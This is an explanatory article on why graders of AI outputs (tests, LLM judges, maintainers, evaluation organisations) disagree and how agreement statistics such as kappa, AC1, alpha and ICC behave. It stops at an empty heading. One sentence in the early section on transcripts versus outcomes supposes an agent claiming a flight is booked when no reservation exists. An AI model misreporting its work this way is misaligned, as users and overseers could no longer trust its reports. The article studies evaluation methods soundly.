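# Disagreement between graders of AI outputs: what it shows about a measurement, and how to respond

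## What does it mean when graders of AI outputs disagree?

People who build or buy an AI system judge it largely by the grades its outputs receive. A grader is anything that gives an output a verdict or a score. It may be a person, an automatic check, an organisation that runs evaluations, or an LLM judge, which is a large language model prompted to grade outputs. Graders often disagree about a single output, or about which of two systems is better. The disagreement has several possible causes, and a remedy for one can be useless against another.

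In a hypothetical case, a small company makes software that exports invoices to an accounting program, and the export crashes whenever a customer has no postal address on file. A coding agent, an AI system that reads and edits source code by itself, receives the bug report and writes a patch that exports a blank line in place of a missing address. The automatic tests pass, including one that exports an invoice without an address. An LLM judge is given the bug report and the patch, is asked whether this is "an acceptable fix for the reported problem", and approves it. The maintainer, the programmer who decides what goes into the project, would reject it because at this company an invoice without an address has to wait until someone in the office fills the address in. Everyone there knows this rule, but it isn't written in the code or the documentation.

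The maintainer may be right and the other two graders mistaken, but the tests correctly showed that the export no longer crashes, and another maintainer might well accept the patch and deal with the address rule separately. The situation is fairly ordinary. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) describes patches that follow the prompt, match the local style and pass the tests, yet break a business rule that isn't in the repository.

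### What each grader has to go on

An automatic check compares a result with something a programmer specified beforehand. It is fast and cheap and usually gives the same answer every time, but it covers only the behaviour that somebody thought to encode. It can also be too strict. Many coding benchmarks take their tests from real projects, where programmers wrote them to validate one particular change. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that such tests are not neutral between different ways of solving the problem, so a correct patch that takes another approach may fail.

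Graders may also disagree because they check different parts of an agent's work. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from the AI developer Anthropic, distinguishes the transcript (the full record of what an agent wrote and did) from the outcome (the state of things when it stopped). An agent can say it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. A grader with only the transcript may miss this, and one with only the database will miss rudeness to the customer.

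An LLM judge works from the text in its prompt. It can grade open-ended work that no test could cover, but it does not run the code unless it has tools, and it cannot apply a house rule that is absent from both its prompt and its training. Its verdict can also change between runs. Anthropic advises teams to calibrate such judges against people.

People use knowledge that isn't on the page, as the maintainer did in objecting to the blank address line. But a customer, a paid crowd worker and a specialist will notice different faults in the same answer. The research organisation METR had maintainers of real projects review agents' patches that had already passed an automatic grader. According to METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the maintainers could reject a patch because it failed at its core function, broke other code or was of poor code quality. A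 complaint about core function contradicts the tests on something they were meant to check, whereas a complaint about quality concerns something they never checked. METR also gave the maintainers human-written patches that the projects had accepted long before, to allow for variation in maintainers' own decisions.

An organisation that evaluates AI systems is also a grader, but it does more than judge outputs. It chooses the tasks, the tools the AI system may use, the number of attempts, the graders and how to combine their verdicts. Two organisations can therefore publish conflicting results even if they would agree about every output they both looked at.

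Im (2026) argues in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* that graders of agents that handle customers' requests catch different failures because they have different inputs. One grader compares the final database with the correct one, another is a judge that reads the conversation, and a third applies a rule to the log of changes. A team that uses only one of them will notice only the failures that grader can catch.

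### One output, one score, one ranking

Graders can disagree about a single item (one output or one pair of outputs), a system's average score, or the ranking of several systems. Each kind of disagreement can occur without the others.

Suppose two graders mark the same twenty patches, ten from agent A and ten from agent B. For agent A, one grader passes patches 1 to 7 and the other passes patches 4 to 10. For agent B, one passes patches 1 to 5 and the other passes patches 6 to 10. Both graders give A seven out of ten and B five out of ten, so they agree that A is ahead even though they disagree on sixteen of the twenty patches.

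Sometimes only the averages differ. Suppose two organisations run identical tests and let each agent try each of ten bugs three times. One counts a bug as fixed if any attempt passes, the other only if all three do. Agent A might score nine under the lenient rule and six under the strict one, while agent B scores seven and four. The organisations agree on whether each patch passes and both rank A first, but their scores for each agent differ by three. Both rules are defensible. Anthropic recommends the lenient kind of rule for tools where one success is enough, and the strict kind where customers expect the same behaviour every time.

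Two organisations can rank agents differently even when they agree on every mark and every average. For example, if agent A scores 9, 5 and 5 on three tasks and agent B scores 6 on each, an organisation that ranks by average puts A first, but one that ranks by tasks won puts B first, because B scores higher on two of the three.

These last two conflicts arise when marks are combined. If graders mark the same items and combine the marks in the same way, their averages can differ only if some of their marks do, and their rankings by average can differ only if some of their averages do. But a difference in marks need not change the averages, and a difference in averages need not change the ranking. For example, if one grader gives every answer one point less than another, the two disagree on every item and every average but produce the same ranking.

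Agreement on a ranking can also mean less than it seems to. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), on grading search systems, observes that graders agree on an order more easily when there are many varied systems. They may all rank the worst system last and still be unable to tell which of the top two is better, which is often the comparison a buyer needs. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, therefore look separately at conclusions about pairs of systems, and ask whether a judge's verdicts favour one system clearly enough to support any conclusion.

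Whether agreement on individual items or on rankings matters more depends on the decision. The maintainer has one patch to accept or reject, while a company choosing between two agents cares about which ranks higher. An agreement coefficient, the usual single-number summary of how well graders agree, generally describes verdicts on items and may be a poor guide to whether graders would rank the agents the same way.

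### What a measurement needs

The construct is the property that an evaluation is meant to measure, such as body weight for a bathroom scale. Most constructs in AI evaluation, including "an acceptable fix", are harder to measure. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) contrasts accuracy on textbook questions in linear algebra, which anyone can count, with "mathematical reasoning", which nobody can observe directly and which evaluators have to approach through a definition and a set of stand-ins. Evaluators need stronger evidence the further their claims go beyond what they counted.

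Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, separate arguments about a concept from arguments about the instrument used to measure it, which people tend to have at once. In the example, the conceptual question is whether an acceptable fix has to respect the office's address rule. If it does, the question about the instrument is whether anybody has given the judge that rule. The company could spend a long time improving the judge's prompt before noticing that it had never decided what counts as an acceptable fix.

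Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed. If someone steps on a scale three times in a minute and it reads 66, 73 and 69 kilograms, the scale is unreliable. An LLM judge can be tested the same way, by having it grade an agent's patch again with the same prompt. If the agent writes a new patch in the meantime, a different verdict is not evidence that the judge is unreliable, because the judge is grading different work.

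Validity is how far the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct. A scale that always shows two kilograms too many is perfectly reliable, but the weight it shows is wrong. Validity also describes a use of the reading more than the device itself. A well-adjusted scale gives a valid measure of weight but a poor measure of fitness. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (AERA, APA and NCME, 2014) treats the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" as a mistake, because evidence can support one interpretation of a score but not another. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) applies the same idea to LLM judges and distinguishes measuring a construct from merely correlating with it. For instance, a judge that rewards tidy code will agree with the maintainers as long as the tidy patches happen to be the good ones.

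A grader's scope of validity is the range of tasks, outputs and conditions for which its scores can be interpreted as intended. A bathroom scale works for an adult on a hard floor, but it is no use for weighing a letter and may give a wrong reading on thick carpet. Wallach and colleagues therefore want evaluators to re-examine validity whenever they use an instrument in a new setting. The company's tests are valid for the behaviour they encode, which does not include the address rule.

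An unreliable measure cannot be valid for individual items. If a judge approves the invoice patch on one run and rejects it on the next, at most one of those verdicts is correct. The verdict depends partly on chance, so someone who sees only one run can't tell whether its verdict is correct.

Random errors affect an average less than a single verdict, because they partly cancel. If a judge gets one verdict in five wrong at random, whether the patch is good or bad, an agent with 90 good patches in a hundred would score about 74, and an agent with 60 would score about 56. The order is right, although no single verdict deserves much trust. But the scores are still off, and the gap between the agents has shrunk from 30 points to 18. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, likewise explains how a single graded response can be very noisy while a long benchmark ranks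 systems steadily.

Repeating a test does not correct an error that is the same every time. The company's tests will pass a patch that breaks the address rule no matter how many times the company runs them. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) classifies random errors as problems of reliability and systematic errors as problems of validity, so a grader can be highly reliable and still not be valid.

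### Four explanations of a conflict

There are four explanations worth testing for why the tests, the judge and the maintainer disagree about the invoice patch, and each predicts something the company could look for.

The measurement may be unstable, in which case the conflict should come and go while nothing relevant changes. The judge might approve seven times and reject three when given the same prompt ten times. The maintainer might accept the patch if shown it again in a month. Tests can also give different results if they depend on timing or a network connection. If all three verdicts stay the same when repeated, instability is a poor explanation of this conflict.

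The rubric, the written criteria that graders have to apply, may also allow several reasonable verdicts. Here the rubric is a single line about "the reported problem", and the bug report mentions only a crash. One competent maintainer could accept the fix because the crash is gone and the address rule needs a separate change, while another could reject any fix that sends out incomplete invoices. If this explanation is right, qualified people will split, each will give the same verdict when asked again, and they will agree once the criterion is rewritten to settle how the address rule counts. Anthropic's guide suggests a standard that this rubric would probably fail: two experts in the field, working independently, should reach the same verdict.

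Perhaps the graders measure different things, each validly within a narrow scope. The tests measure whether the export runs to the end, the judge assesses whether the patch is a sensible answer to the bug report as written, and the maintainer decides whether the project should accept it. The tests and the judge can then be right to pass the patch, and the maintainer right to reject it. If so, the verdicts should be stable, and experts should agree when asked each narrow question separately. Disagreements should also cluster on patches that touch an unwritten rule and be rare on patches that, say, correct a misspelt menu entry. The company can easily check further by adding the address rule to the judge's prompt. If the judge now rejects the patch, it had lacked the information. If it still approves, the company has reason to doubt that the judge's verdicts are valid for house rules at all.

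The remaining possibility is that the AI systems really differ, which one patch from one agent cannot show. If the company gives the same bug reports to a second agent, the tests might favour the first agent while the maintainers favour the second. The first may be better at removing the fault that a report describes, and the second better at finding out how a project does things before it edits anything. In that case, on the invoice bug, the second agent should hold the incomplete invoice back on most attempts, and the first should usually export it with a blank line. The tests and the maintainers should also continue to favour different agents with new bug reports, new maintainers and repeated grading. If the rankings changed with every repetition, that would suggest the measurement is unstable.

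Several of these explanations can hold at once, and one can cause another. A vague rubric may leave a judge so close to the borderline that random variation between runs decides its verdict, so the ambiguity shows up as instability. Two agents may differ in how well they follow house rules, but only a grader whose scope includes those rules will detect it, so a real difference between the agents shows up as a disagreement between graders. A remedy may also settle the verdict without addressing why the graders disagreed. Taking a majority vote over ten runs of the judge would steady its verdict but wouldn't supply the address rule missing from its prompt. Escalating the patch to a more senior maintainer would settle whether it goes in, but might leave everyone as unsure as before about the cause of the disagreement.

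## How is agreement between graders measured?

The company in the invoice example could have its LLM judge and its maintainer each review the same hundred patches and flag any that break a house rule. The raw agreement is the share of patches on which their verdicts match. It is easy to calculate, but it may be high only because both graders seldom flag anything.

### Two tables with the same raw agreement

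Suppose the judge and the maintainer each flag 10 patches and have 5 of them in common.

| | Maintainer flags | Maintainer passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Judge passes | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 5 + 85 = 90 patches, so their raw agreement (p_o, for "observed") is 0.90. Now suppose house rules come up far more often, so each grader flags 50 patches, 45 of which are flagged by both.

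| | Maintainer flags | Maintainer passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Judge passes | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Raw agreement is 0.90 again, but the agreement expected by chance (p_e) differs between the two cases. In the first case, if two people each flagged ten of the hundred patches at random, the probability that both flag a given patch would be 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and the probability that both pass it would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so p_e is 0.82. In the second case, the same calculation gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50.

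Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, is the share of the room above chance that the graders' agreement fills:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Kappa is 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44 for the first table and 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80 for the second. It is 1 when graders always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Chance agreement is the agreement that would arise if the two sets of verdicts were unrelated but each grader kept the same overall rate of flags. In *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark on bias in news articles, one grader found a certain kind of bias in three of 50 articles and another found it in four. They agreed on 45 articles, a rate of 0.90, but chance agreement was 0.87, so kappa was only 0.23. These counts imply that both graders found the bias in just one article.

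Kappa depends on how common each verdict is, so it also depends on which items go into the table. *CheckerBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can write tools that find bugs in code, gives the counts for six tables of 100 items, each comparing an LLM judge with the majority of three people. Kappa calculated from these counts ranges from 0.76 to 0.86 across the separate tables and averages 0.82, but it is 0.85 when all 600 items are pooled. The pooled kappa is higher than the average, even though the judge agreed with the majority no more often, because some tables had mostly positive verdicts and others mostly negative ones, and combining them lowered chance agreement to about one half.

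### When one verdict is rare

A kappa of 0.44 can seem oddly low for two graders who agree on 90 patches in a hundred. The statistician Kilem Gwet's alternative, AC1, has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. Cohen's term is calculated as if graders could have given every verdict at random. Gwet's is calculated as if they guess on only some of the items, and on fewer of them the more lopsided the verdicts are. With two possible verdicts, p_e becomes 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of items that the graders flag. For the first table that is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.88. For the second table AC1 is 0.80, the same as kappa. The first pair of graders therefore scores lower than the second on kappa but higher on AC1.

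Real data can produce a larger gap between kappa and AC1. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), people answered yes to one criterion in only 11.8% of cases, and their kappa was 0.411 while their AC1 was 0.846. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), three graders were unanimous on 84% of the items in one language. Their AC1 was 0.88, but their Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two graders, was 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero.

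The argument for AC1 is that a few rare items shouldn't give generally consistent graders a very low score. But AC1 can also give a high score to graders whose judgments are unrelated. If the judge and the maintainer each flagged ten of the hundred patches at random, they would agree on about 82. Kappa would be 0, but AC1 would be (0.82 − 0.18) / 0.82 = 0.78.

The better coefficient seems to depend on what the company wants to know. If it uses the judge to catch the few patches that break a house rule, 0.88 is misleading, because both graders flagged only 5 of the 15 patches that either one flagged. If it wants to know how often a second grader would overturn a recorded verdict, it can use the raw agreement rate, without correcting for chance. The four counts in the table are enough for either purpose, and readers can use them to calculate whichever coefficient they prefer.

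*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) shows that judges can agree with people on most items and still miss most of the rare ones that matter. LLM judges checked pairs of sentences in a grammar benchmark, about 5.5% of which deserved a flag. Their verdicts matched the human majority on 94 to 95% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But they found only 9 to 20% of the pairs that deserved a flag, while a single person found 47%.

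Papers use two remedies. The first is the F1 score, which leaves out the items that neither grader flagged. For the first table it is 2 × 5 / (10 + 10) = 0.50. *BAIT* uses it where graders mark passages of free text, because free text has no fixed set of unmarked items from which to calculate chance agreement. The second is to choose the doubly graded items so that each verdict is equally common. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026) does this because its judge labels about 79% of facts as supported, and a grader who always answered "supported" would otherwise agree with it 79% of the time. The resulting kappa describes the balanced sample, so a figure for items in their natural proportions requires reweighting the sample to match them.

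### Ordered scores and larger groups of graders

Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements as equal. This suits labels such as "pass" and "fail" but not a scale from 0 to 4, where graders who give 3 and 4 disagree much less than graders who give 0 and 4. Weighted kappa penalizes larger disagreements more. With quadratic weights, the usual choice, the penalty is the square of the distance between the scores, so a one-step difference has a penalty of 1 and a four-step difference has a penalty of 16. Weighted kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the observed penalty to the penalty expected by chance.

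Kappa can vary a great deal with the choice of weights. In *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), two people graded the same 100 outputs and gave the same verdict on 76 of them. Their kappa was 0.557 without weights, 0.806 with quadratic weights, and 0.677 with the scale merged into two categories. The weighted figure is suitable if a near miss does little harm, and the two-category figure if only one boundary on the scale matters.

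Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible than kappa because it works with any number of graders, with missing grades, and with labels, ranks or numbers. It is 1 minus observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha estimates chance from all the graders' verdicts pooled together, whereas kappa uses each grader's own rates. For the first table above, alpha is 0.45, almost the same as kappa. The two differ more when one grader uses a verdict much more often than the other.

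The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits numerical scores. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the items rather than from the graders or noise. An analysis of variance components can separate the graders' share from the noise. The ICC has several versions, and a report has to name the one it uses. If one grader consistently scores higher than another, the version for absolute agreement counts the difference as disagreement, while the version for consistency ignores it.

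Suppose a person scores five answers 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and a judge scores them 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation is 1, because it measures whether scores rise and fall together, and adding or subtracting a constant doesn't change that. The ICC for consistency is also 1, but the ICC for absolute agreement is 0.56. If the pass mark is 7, the person passes three answers and the judge passes one.

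Gaps like this occur in practice. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had 12 LLM judges score essays from a Brazilian national exam on a scale of 0 to 1000, and measured each judge's severity, its consistent tendency to score lower or higher than others. The most lenient and most severe judges were 219 points apart. On a second set of essays, the judges' spread was 15 to 33% of the scale, while two trained people differed by about 1%. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), which compares 54 language models as judges, also concludes that correlation alone is not enough to evaluate a judge. Correlation is a poor guide when a team applies a pass mark or compares scores from different judges.

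The grading scale also affects agreement. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) collected scores from people and language models on three scales across six benchmarks. It found that absolute agreement between the two groups changed substantially with the scale and was highest on a scale from 0 to 5.

An ICC can describe the reliability of one grader's scores or of a panel's average, which are different quantities. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Krippendorff's alpha for a single person's grade is 0.571, while the ICC for the panel's average is 0.802. Averaging over three graders would produce about that increase. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people whose scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967 reached an ICC of 0.996 as a panel. A company that will have one person grade each patch needs the single-grader figure.

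### Why fixed cut-offs have weak grounds

Reports often call a kappa above 0.6 "substantial" or "good". The statisticians Landis and Koch proposed the most common set of such labels in 1977, and admitted that the divisions were arbitrary. A cut-off also doesn't adjust for how serious a wrong verdict would be or how common each verdict is. The second factor alone accounts for the difference between the kappas of 0.44 and 0.80 in the two tables above.

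The same grades can meet one convention for acceptable agreement and fail another. The single-grade alpha of 0.571 in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* is below the level Krippendorff treats as reliable, while the panel's 0.802 counts as good under a different convention. The plan for *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026), a paper on AI-written reports about humanitarian emergencies, required agreement of at least 0.7 but didn't name the statistic. All four judges reached 0.7 on raw agreement, but only one did on kappa.

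Fixing a cut-off in advance at least stops researchers from choosing one that their judge happens to pass. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026) set floors of 0.80 and 0.667 for agreement among its experts, as a condition for calling any judge adequate. The experts reached alphas of only 0.53 and 0.49, so the evaluators gave no verdict on the judges. The better judge nevertheless agreed with an expert more closely (a kappa of 0.59) than two experts agreed with each other (0.48). Withholding a verdict was reasonable, since matching experts who often conflict is weak evidence that a judge is right. But the failure to reach 0.667 was mainly a finding about the experts or the task, which a cut-off applied to the judge alone would not have revealed.

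### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) argue that people who validate LLM judges rely too much on raw agreement. They tested 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026, in 118 runs that produced about 541,000 judgments. They used 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, each between two chatbot answers, for which experts had chosen A, B or a tie. JudgeBench has 350 items with objectively correct answers, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs in which one answer is labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The judges' built-in reasoning was switched off or limited where possible, so the results may not apply to judges that reason at length.

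Their main result is the difference between raw agreement and kappa, which they call kappa deflation. On MT-Bench it ranged from 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points across judges, with an average of 38.6. The average was about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. They write that a judge with "85% agreement" on MT-Bench has a kappa of about 0.48, and they attribute the difference to chance agreement.

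This does not follow from their numbers. They put chance agreement on MT-Bench at about one third, as it would be with three equally common labels, so raw agreement of 0.85 gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / 0.67, or 0.78. A kappa of 0.48 would require chance agreement of 0.71.

The likely explanation is that the raw figure leaves out every comparison the experts called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. Norman and colleagues count three labels, which implies that kappa includes ties, but they don't say so directly. If kappa also left out ties, there would be two labels, chance agreement would be about one half and kappa would be about 0.70. If kappa includes ties, 0.48 corresponds to raw agreement of about 0.65, which fits other evidence about this benchmark. *MindTailor* (2026) quotes the original MT-Bench study as finding that people agreed on about 63% of comparisons with ties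 included and 81% without. The table of datasets in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) gives raw agreement of 0.66 and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.49 for three experts on 120 MT-Bench items.

Of the 37 points between 0.85 and 0.48, roughly 20 come from putting the ties back in and 17 from the correction for chance. The gap shows that judges and experts often differ over what counts as a tie, and this is hidden when ties are left out. If a third of the comparisons are ties, the judges match the experts on only about a quarter of those. But the gap doesn't show that most of a judge's apparent agreement is luck. The judges' kappas on MT-Bench, from 0.38 to 0.51, are also not far from the 0.49 that experts reached among themselves, although on a different selection of items.

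Norman and colleagues also write that balanced labels raise chance agreement, but the two tables of patches show the opposite, with chance agreement of 0.82 for the lopsided verdicts and 0.50 for the balanced ones. The gap between raw agreement and kappa equals (1 − p_o) × p_e / (1 − p_e). When two labels are equally common, this is the rate of disagreement. On RewardBench, for example, the judge GPT-4.1 disagreed with the labels on 9.4% of pairs and had a gap of 9.7 points, so the gap adds almost no information to the raw figure.

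Their results on repeatability don't depend on any of this. They gave each judge the same items several times at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness, and showed each pair in both orders. Qwen 3 8B, a small model, had the most repeatable verdicts on MT-Bench, with an alpha of 0.992 between runs. It also had the largest position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the pair. Norman and colleagues measure this bias as how far the first answer's share of wins is from one half. For Qwen 3 8B it was 0.192, so one of the two places won roughly 69% of the time instead of half. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also consistent but biased, with an alpha of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125.

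The judges' rankings by kappa changed a lot between benchmarks. The largest shift is 14 places according to the abstract but 15 in the full table of ranks, where Llama 3.3 70B falls from fifth on MT-Bench to twentieth on JudgeBench. Many of the smaller shifts may be noise. On MT-Bench, the kappas of judges next to each other in the ranking differ by less than 0.01 on average, and the standard error of one judge's kappa is roughly 0.015. On JudgeBench, which has 350 items, the standard error is about 0.04. Llama's fall is too large to be noise, since its kappa on JudgeBench was 0.28 and mid-ranked judges scored about 0.6. This suggests that a judge that matches people's preferences fairly well may still be poor at recognising a correct answer.

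Norman and colleagues turn their findings into a short validation protocol for anyone about to deploy a judge:

- Report kappa or alpha beside raw agreement, and treat the corrected figure as the headline.
- Show each pair in both orders and report the position bias.
- Repeat the grading at least three times at temperature 0, with caching off so that the judge produces a new verdict each time.
- Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
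- If repeatability is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

Swapping the order and repeating the run take little effort and would have revealed the problem with Qwen 3 8B. The advice about kappa should add that both figures have to cover the same items and labels. The protocol also lacks a human baseline, so it is hard to tell whether 0.48 is poor or about as high as anyone could achieve.

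### Comparing a judge with people

The obvious baseline for a judge's agreement with people is how well people agree with each other, but the comparison is fair only if the judge and the people are compared against the same kind of verdict. Suppose good and bad patches are equally common, and four people and a judge each give the right verdict on 80% of them, making their mistakes independently. Any two people agree on 68% of patches (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The majority verdict of three people is right on about 90%, because single mistakes get outvoted, so the judge agrees with it on 74%. Comparing that 74% with the 68% makes the judge look better than the people, although it is just as accurate as each of them. A fair comparison uses the fourth person, who also agrees with the majority of the other three on 74%.

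*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) had four people grade 168 images. The judge agreed more with their majority grade (kappa of 0.73) than with any one person (0.53 to 0.58). Its kappa with the majority was also higher than the kappa between any two of the people.

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, correct for this with a matched human baseline. They hold out each person in turn, compare that person's scores with the median of the others' scores, and calculate one alpha over all the resulting pairs. They can then compare this baseline with the judge's alpha against the median of the whole panel. As a further check, they treat the judge as another panel member and compare it with individual people, without pooling scores.

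They applied this to three sets of human scores, which rated code summaries, commit messages (the notes programmers attach to their changes) and code readability. On readability, nine students had an alpha of 0.23 among themselves, and the judge, Mistral Large, had 0.28 against their median. The judge's alpha was higher than the students' but lower than the matched baseline of 0.40, though the gap to the baseline was not statistically significant. In all nine comparisons across the three sets, the best judge from each original study fell below the matched baseline. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, did not do consistently better.

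He and colleagues also separately examined the items on which people disagreed most, where AI judges had appeared to outperform humans in earlier research. For commit messages whose scores for explaining the reason for a change were contested, GPT-4 had an alpha of 0.63 against the median, while the people had 0.40 among themselves. The matched baseline was 0.57, which reduced GPT-4's lead from 0.23 to 0.06, and the remaining difference was not significant. GPT-4 did keep a small advantage when it was counted as an additional panel member.

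Part of the remaining problem is selection. If researchers choose items because the human scores conflict, human agreement on those items will be low by construction, while the judge's scores don't affect the choice. To see how much this matters, He and colleagues put a person in the judge's role. On contested code summaries, that person had an apparent lead of 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same summaries was smaller, at 0.26 and 0.30, so it isn't evidence that the model grades better than humans.

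The matched baseline is imperfect because it compares the judge with the median of the whole panel but each person with the median of the others, which is slightly noisier because it pools one fewer score. In a panel of three, that median pools only two scores, which removes little noise. For panels that small, He and colleagues therefore rely more on the control that puts a person in the judge's role.

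A baseline also depends on which people did the grading. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge with two panels that had scored the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowd workers. "Agreement with humans" therefore means little unless the report says who the humans were. Agreement between models can't replace agreement with humans, because models can share errors. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), models agreed with each other at a kappa of about 0.6 on labels where two human graders reached only 0.17.

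### Could the judge take a person's place?

Calderon and colleagues' alternative annotator test turns the comparison into a yes-or-no decision. It requires at least three people to grade the same sample of perhaps 50 to 100 items.

The test sets one person aside and checks, item by item, whether the judge or that person comes closer to the verdicts of the others. It then calculates the share of items on which the judge is at least as close as the person, and the share on which the person is at least as close as the judge. The judge beats that person if its share is significantly larger than the person's share minus an allowance for the cost of human grading. The test repeats this for each of the other people and corrects for making several comparisons. A judge that beats at least half of the people passes.

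The allowance is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled graders and 0.2 for experts. Suppose the judge does at least as well as a crowd worker on 80% of items, and the worker does at least as well as the judge on 85%. Subtracting the allowance lowers the worker's figure to 75%, so the judge can still pass if the sample is large enough to rule out luck. A pass therefore means that the judge is worth using given what people cost, not that it is as good as they are. The allowance is largest for experts, which is defensible because they cost more, but it would be a strange choice for decisions where expertise matters most.

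Calderon and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. No model passed on MT-Bench or SummEval (a set of graded summaries) with a plain prompt, but two passed on SummEval after seeing four worked examples. Results also varied within a dataset. On images of skin lesions, the models passed on questions about colour but struggled with questions about shape.

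The ideal judge for labels, by the test's standard, always predicts the majority verdict. This suits a company that needs one verdict per patch. It is a poor standard if a minority of graders noticed something the others missed, or if the purpose is to record a range of opinion.

### When few items have two grades

Most teams can have only a small part of their items graded twice, and a coefficient from a small overlap may be very uncertain. A standard approximation for the standard error of kappa is the square root of p_o(1 − p_o)/n, divided by 1 − p_e, where n is the number of items. This gives a 95% interval of 0.12 to 0.77 for the first table of patches and 0.68 to 0.92 for the second. Both tables have a hundred items and the same raw agreement, but in the first, kappa depends almost entirely on the few flagged patches. If the graders had shared 3 flags instead of 5, kappa would have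 been 0.22, and with 7 it would have been 0.67.

Published intervals are often this wide. In *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* (2026), a study of newspaper articles, two people graded the same 40 articles and agreed on 75% of them, with a kappa of 0.47 and an interval from 0.16 to 0.73. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery by AI models, reports a kappa of 0.78 between its judge and the human consensus on 73 responses, only nine of which were flattering. The interval runs from 0.42 to 1.00.

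*The Granularity Gap* also shows how having few shared items can distort a summary of agreement among several graders. Its first version reported a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71 for three of its five graders, but the second version withdraws that figure. One pair of graders shared only 18 items, and one of the two had given all 18 the same label, so kappa was uninformative for that pair. Kappa was 0.54 for the two main graders on the 50 items they shared, and 0.31 for all five graders on the items that everyone had graded.

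The choice of items for double grading matters, as well as their number. In the evaluation of Redpine Science, experts labelled a sample of questions, and the evaluators combined these labels with a judge's scores on all 179 questions. The estimated gain for the product was 15.5 points, with an interval from −1.9 to +33.0. The interval was wide largely because the experts had labelled only two of the 88 questions on which the judge's scores showed no difference. Labelling a few more of those 88 would probably have narrowed the interval more than labelling many more of the other questions.

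Statistical models of each grader's habits can make better use of scattered grades, but the benefit is limited. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimates each grader's pattern of errors, and with one expert and one crowd worker it could barely distinguish the two. In some fields, even a modest overlap between graders is hard to get. *Vintage Code, Modern Judges* (Fandina, Amram and colleagues, 2025) describes a shortage of experts in old programming languages such as COBOL, where a team may have very few human labels to check a judge against.

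When crowd workers do the grading, each item often has several human grades, but the graders differ from item to item. The alternative annotator test compares the judge with each person separately, so it can't use people who graded only a handful of items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) offers a successor that doesn't require a record of who gave which grade. It draws items at random, takes three human grades for each, and calculates alpha. It then replaces one of the three grades with the judge's and calculates alpha again. After many such draws, the judge passes if it is statistically clear that including it increases disagreement by no more than a tenth. For example, if the human alpha is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so alpha with the judge included has to stay above 0.56.

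In simulations where the judge was better than the people, the judge passed the test 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200. Omar and colleagues then applied the test to 18 language models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each. On one image dataset with known correct labels, eight of the nine set-ups at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

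The test still needs at least three human grades for every item, and those grades must share some signal. A judge that answered at random began to pass when the human alpha was below 0.1, because replacing one noisy grade with another changes very little. Omar and colleagues therefore advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2. Most of their own datasets of people's preferences between AI outputs fell below that level.

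## Can graders agree and still be wrong?

A judge that agrees with people as often as they agree with each other has passed a useful test. But agreement is evidence that a verdict is right only to the extent that the graders don't make the same mistakes. If the maintainer is right about the invoice patch, the tests and the LLM judge agreed on a wrong verdict because neither had the address rule. A second LLM judge with the same prompt would probably have approved the patch too, and its vote would have added very little evidence.

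### A majority of three

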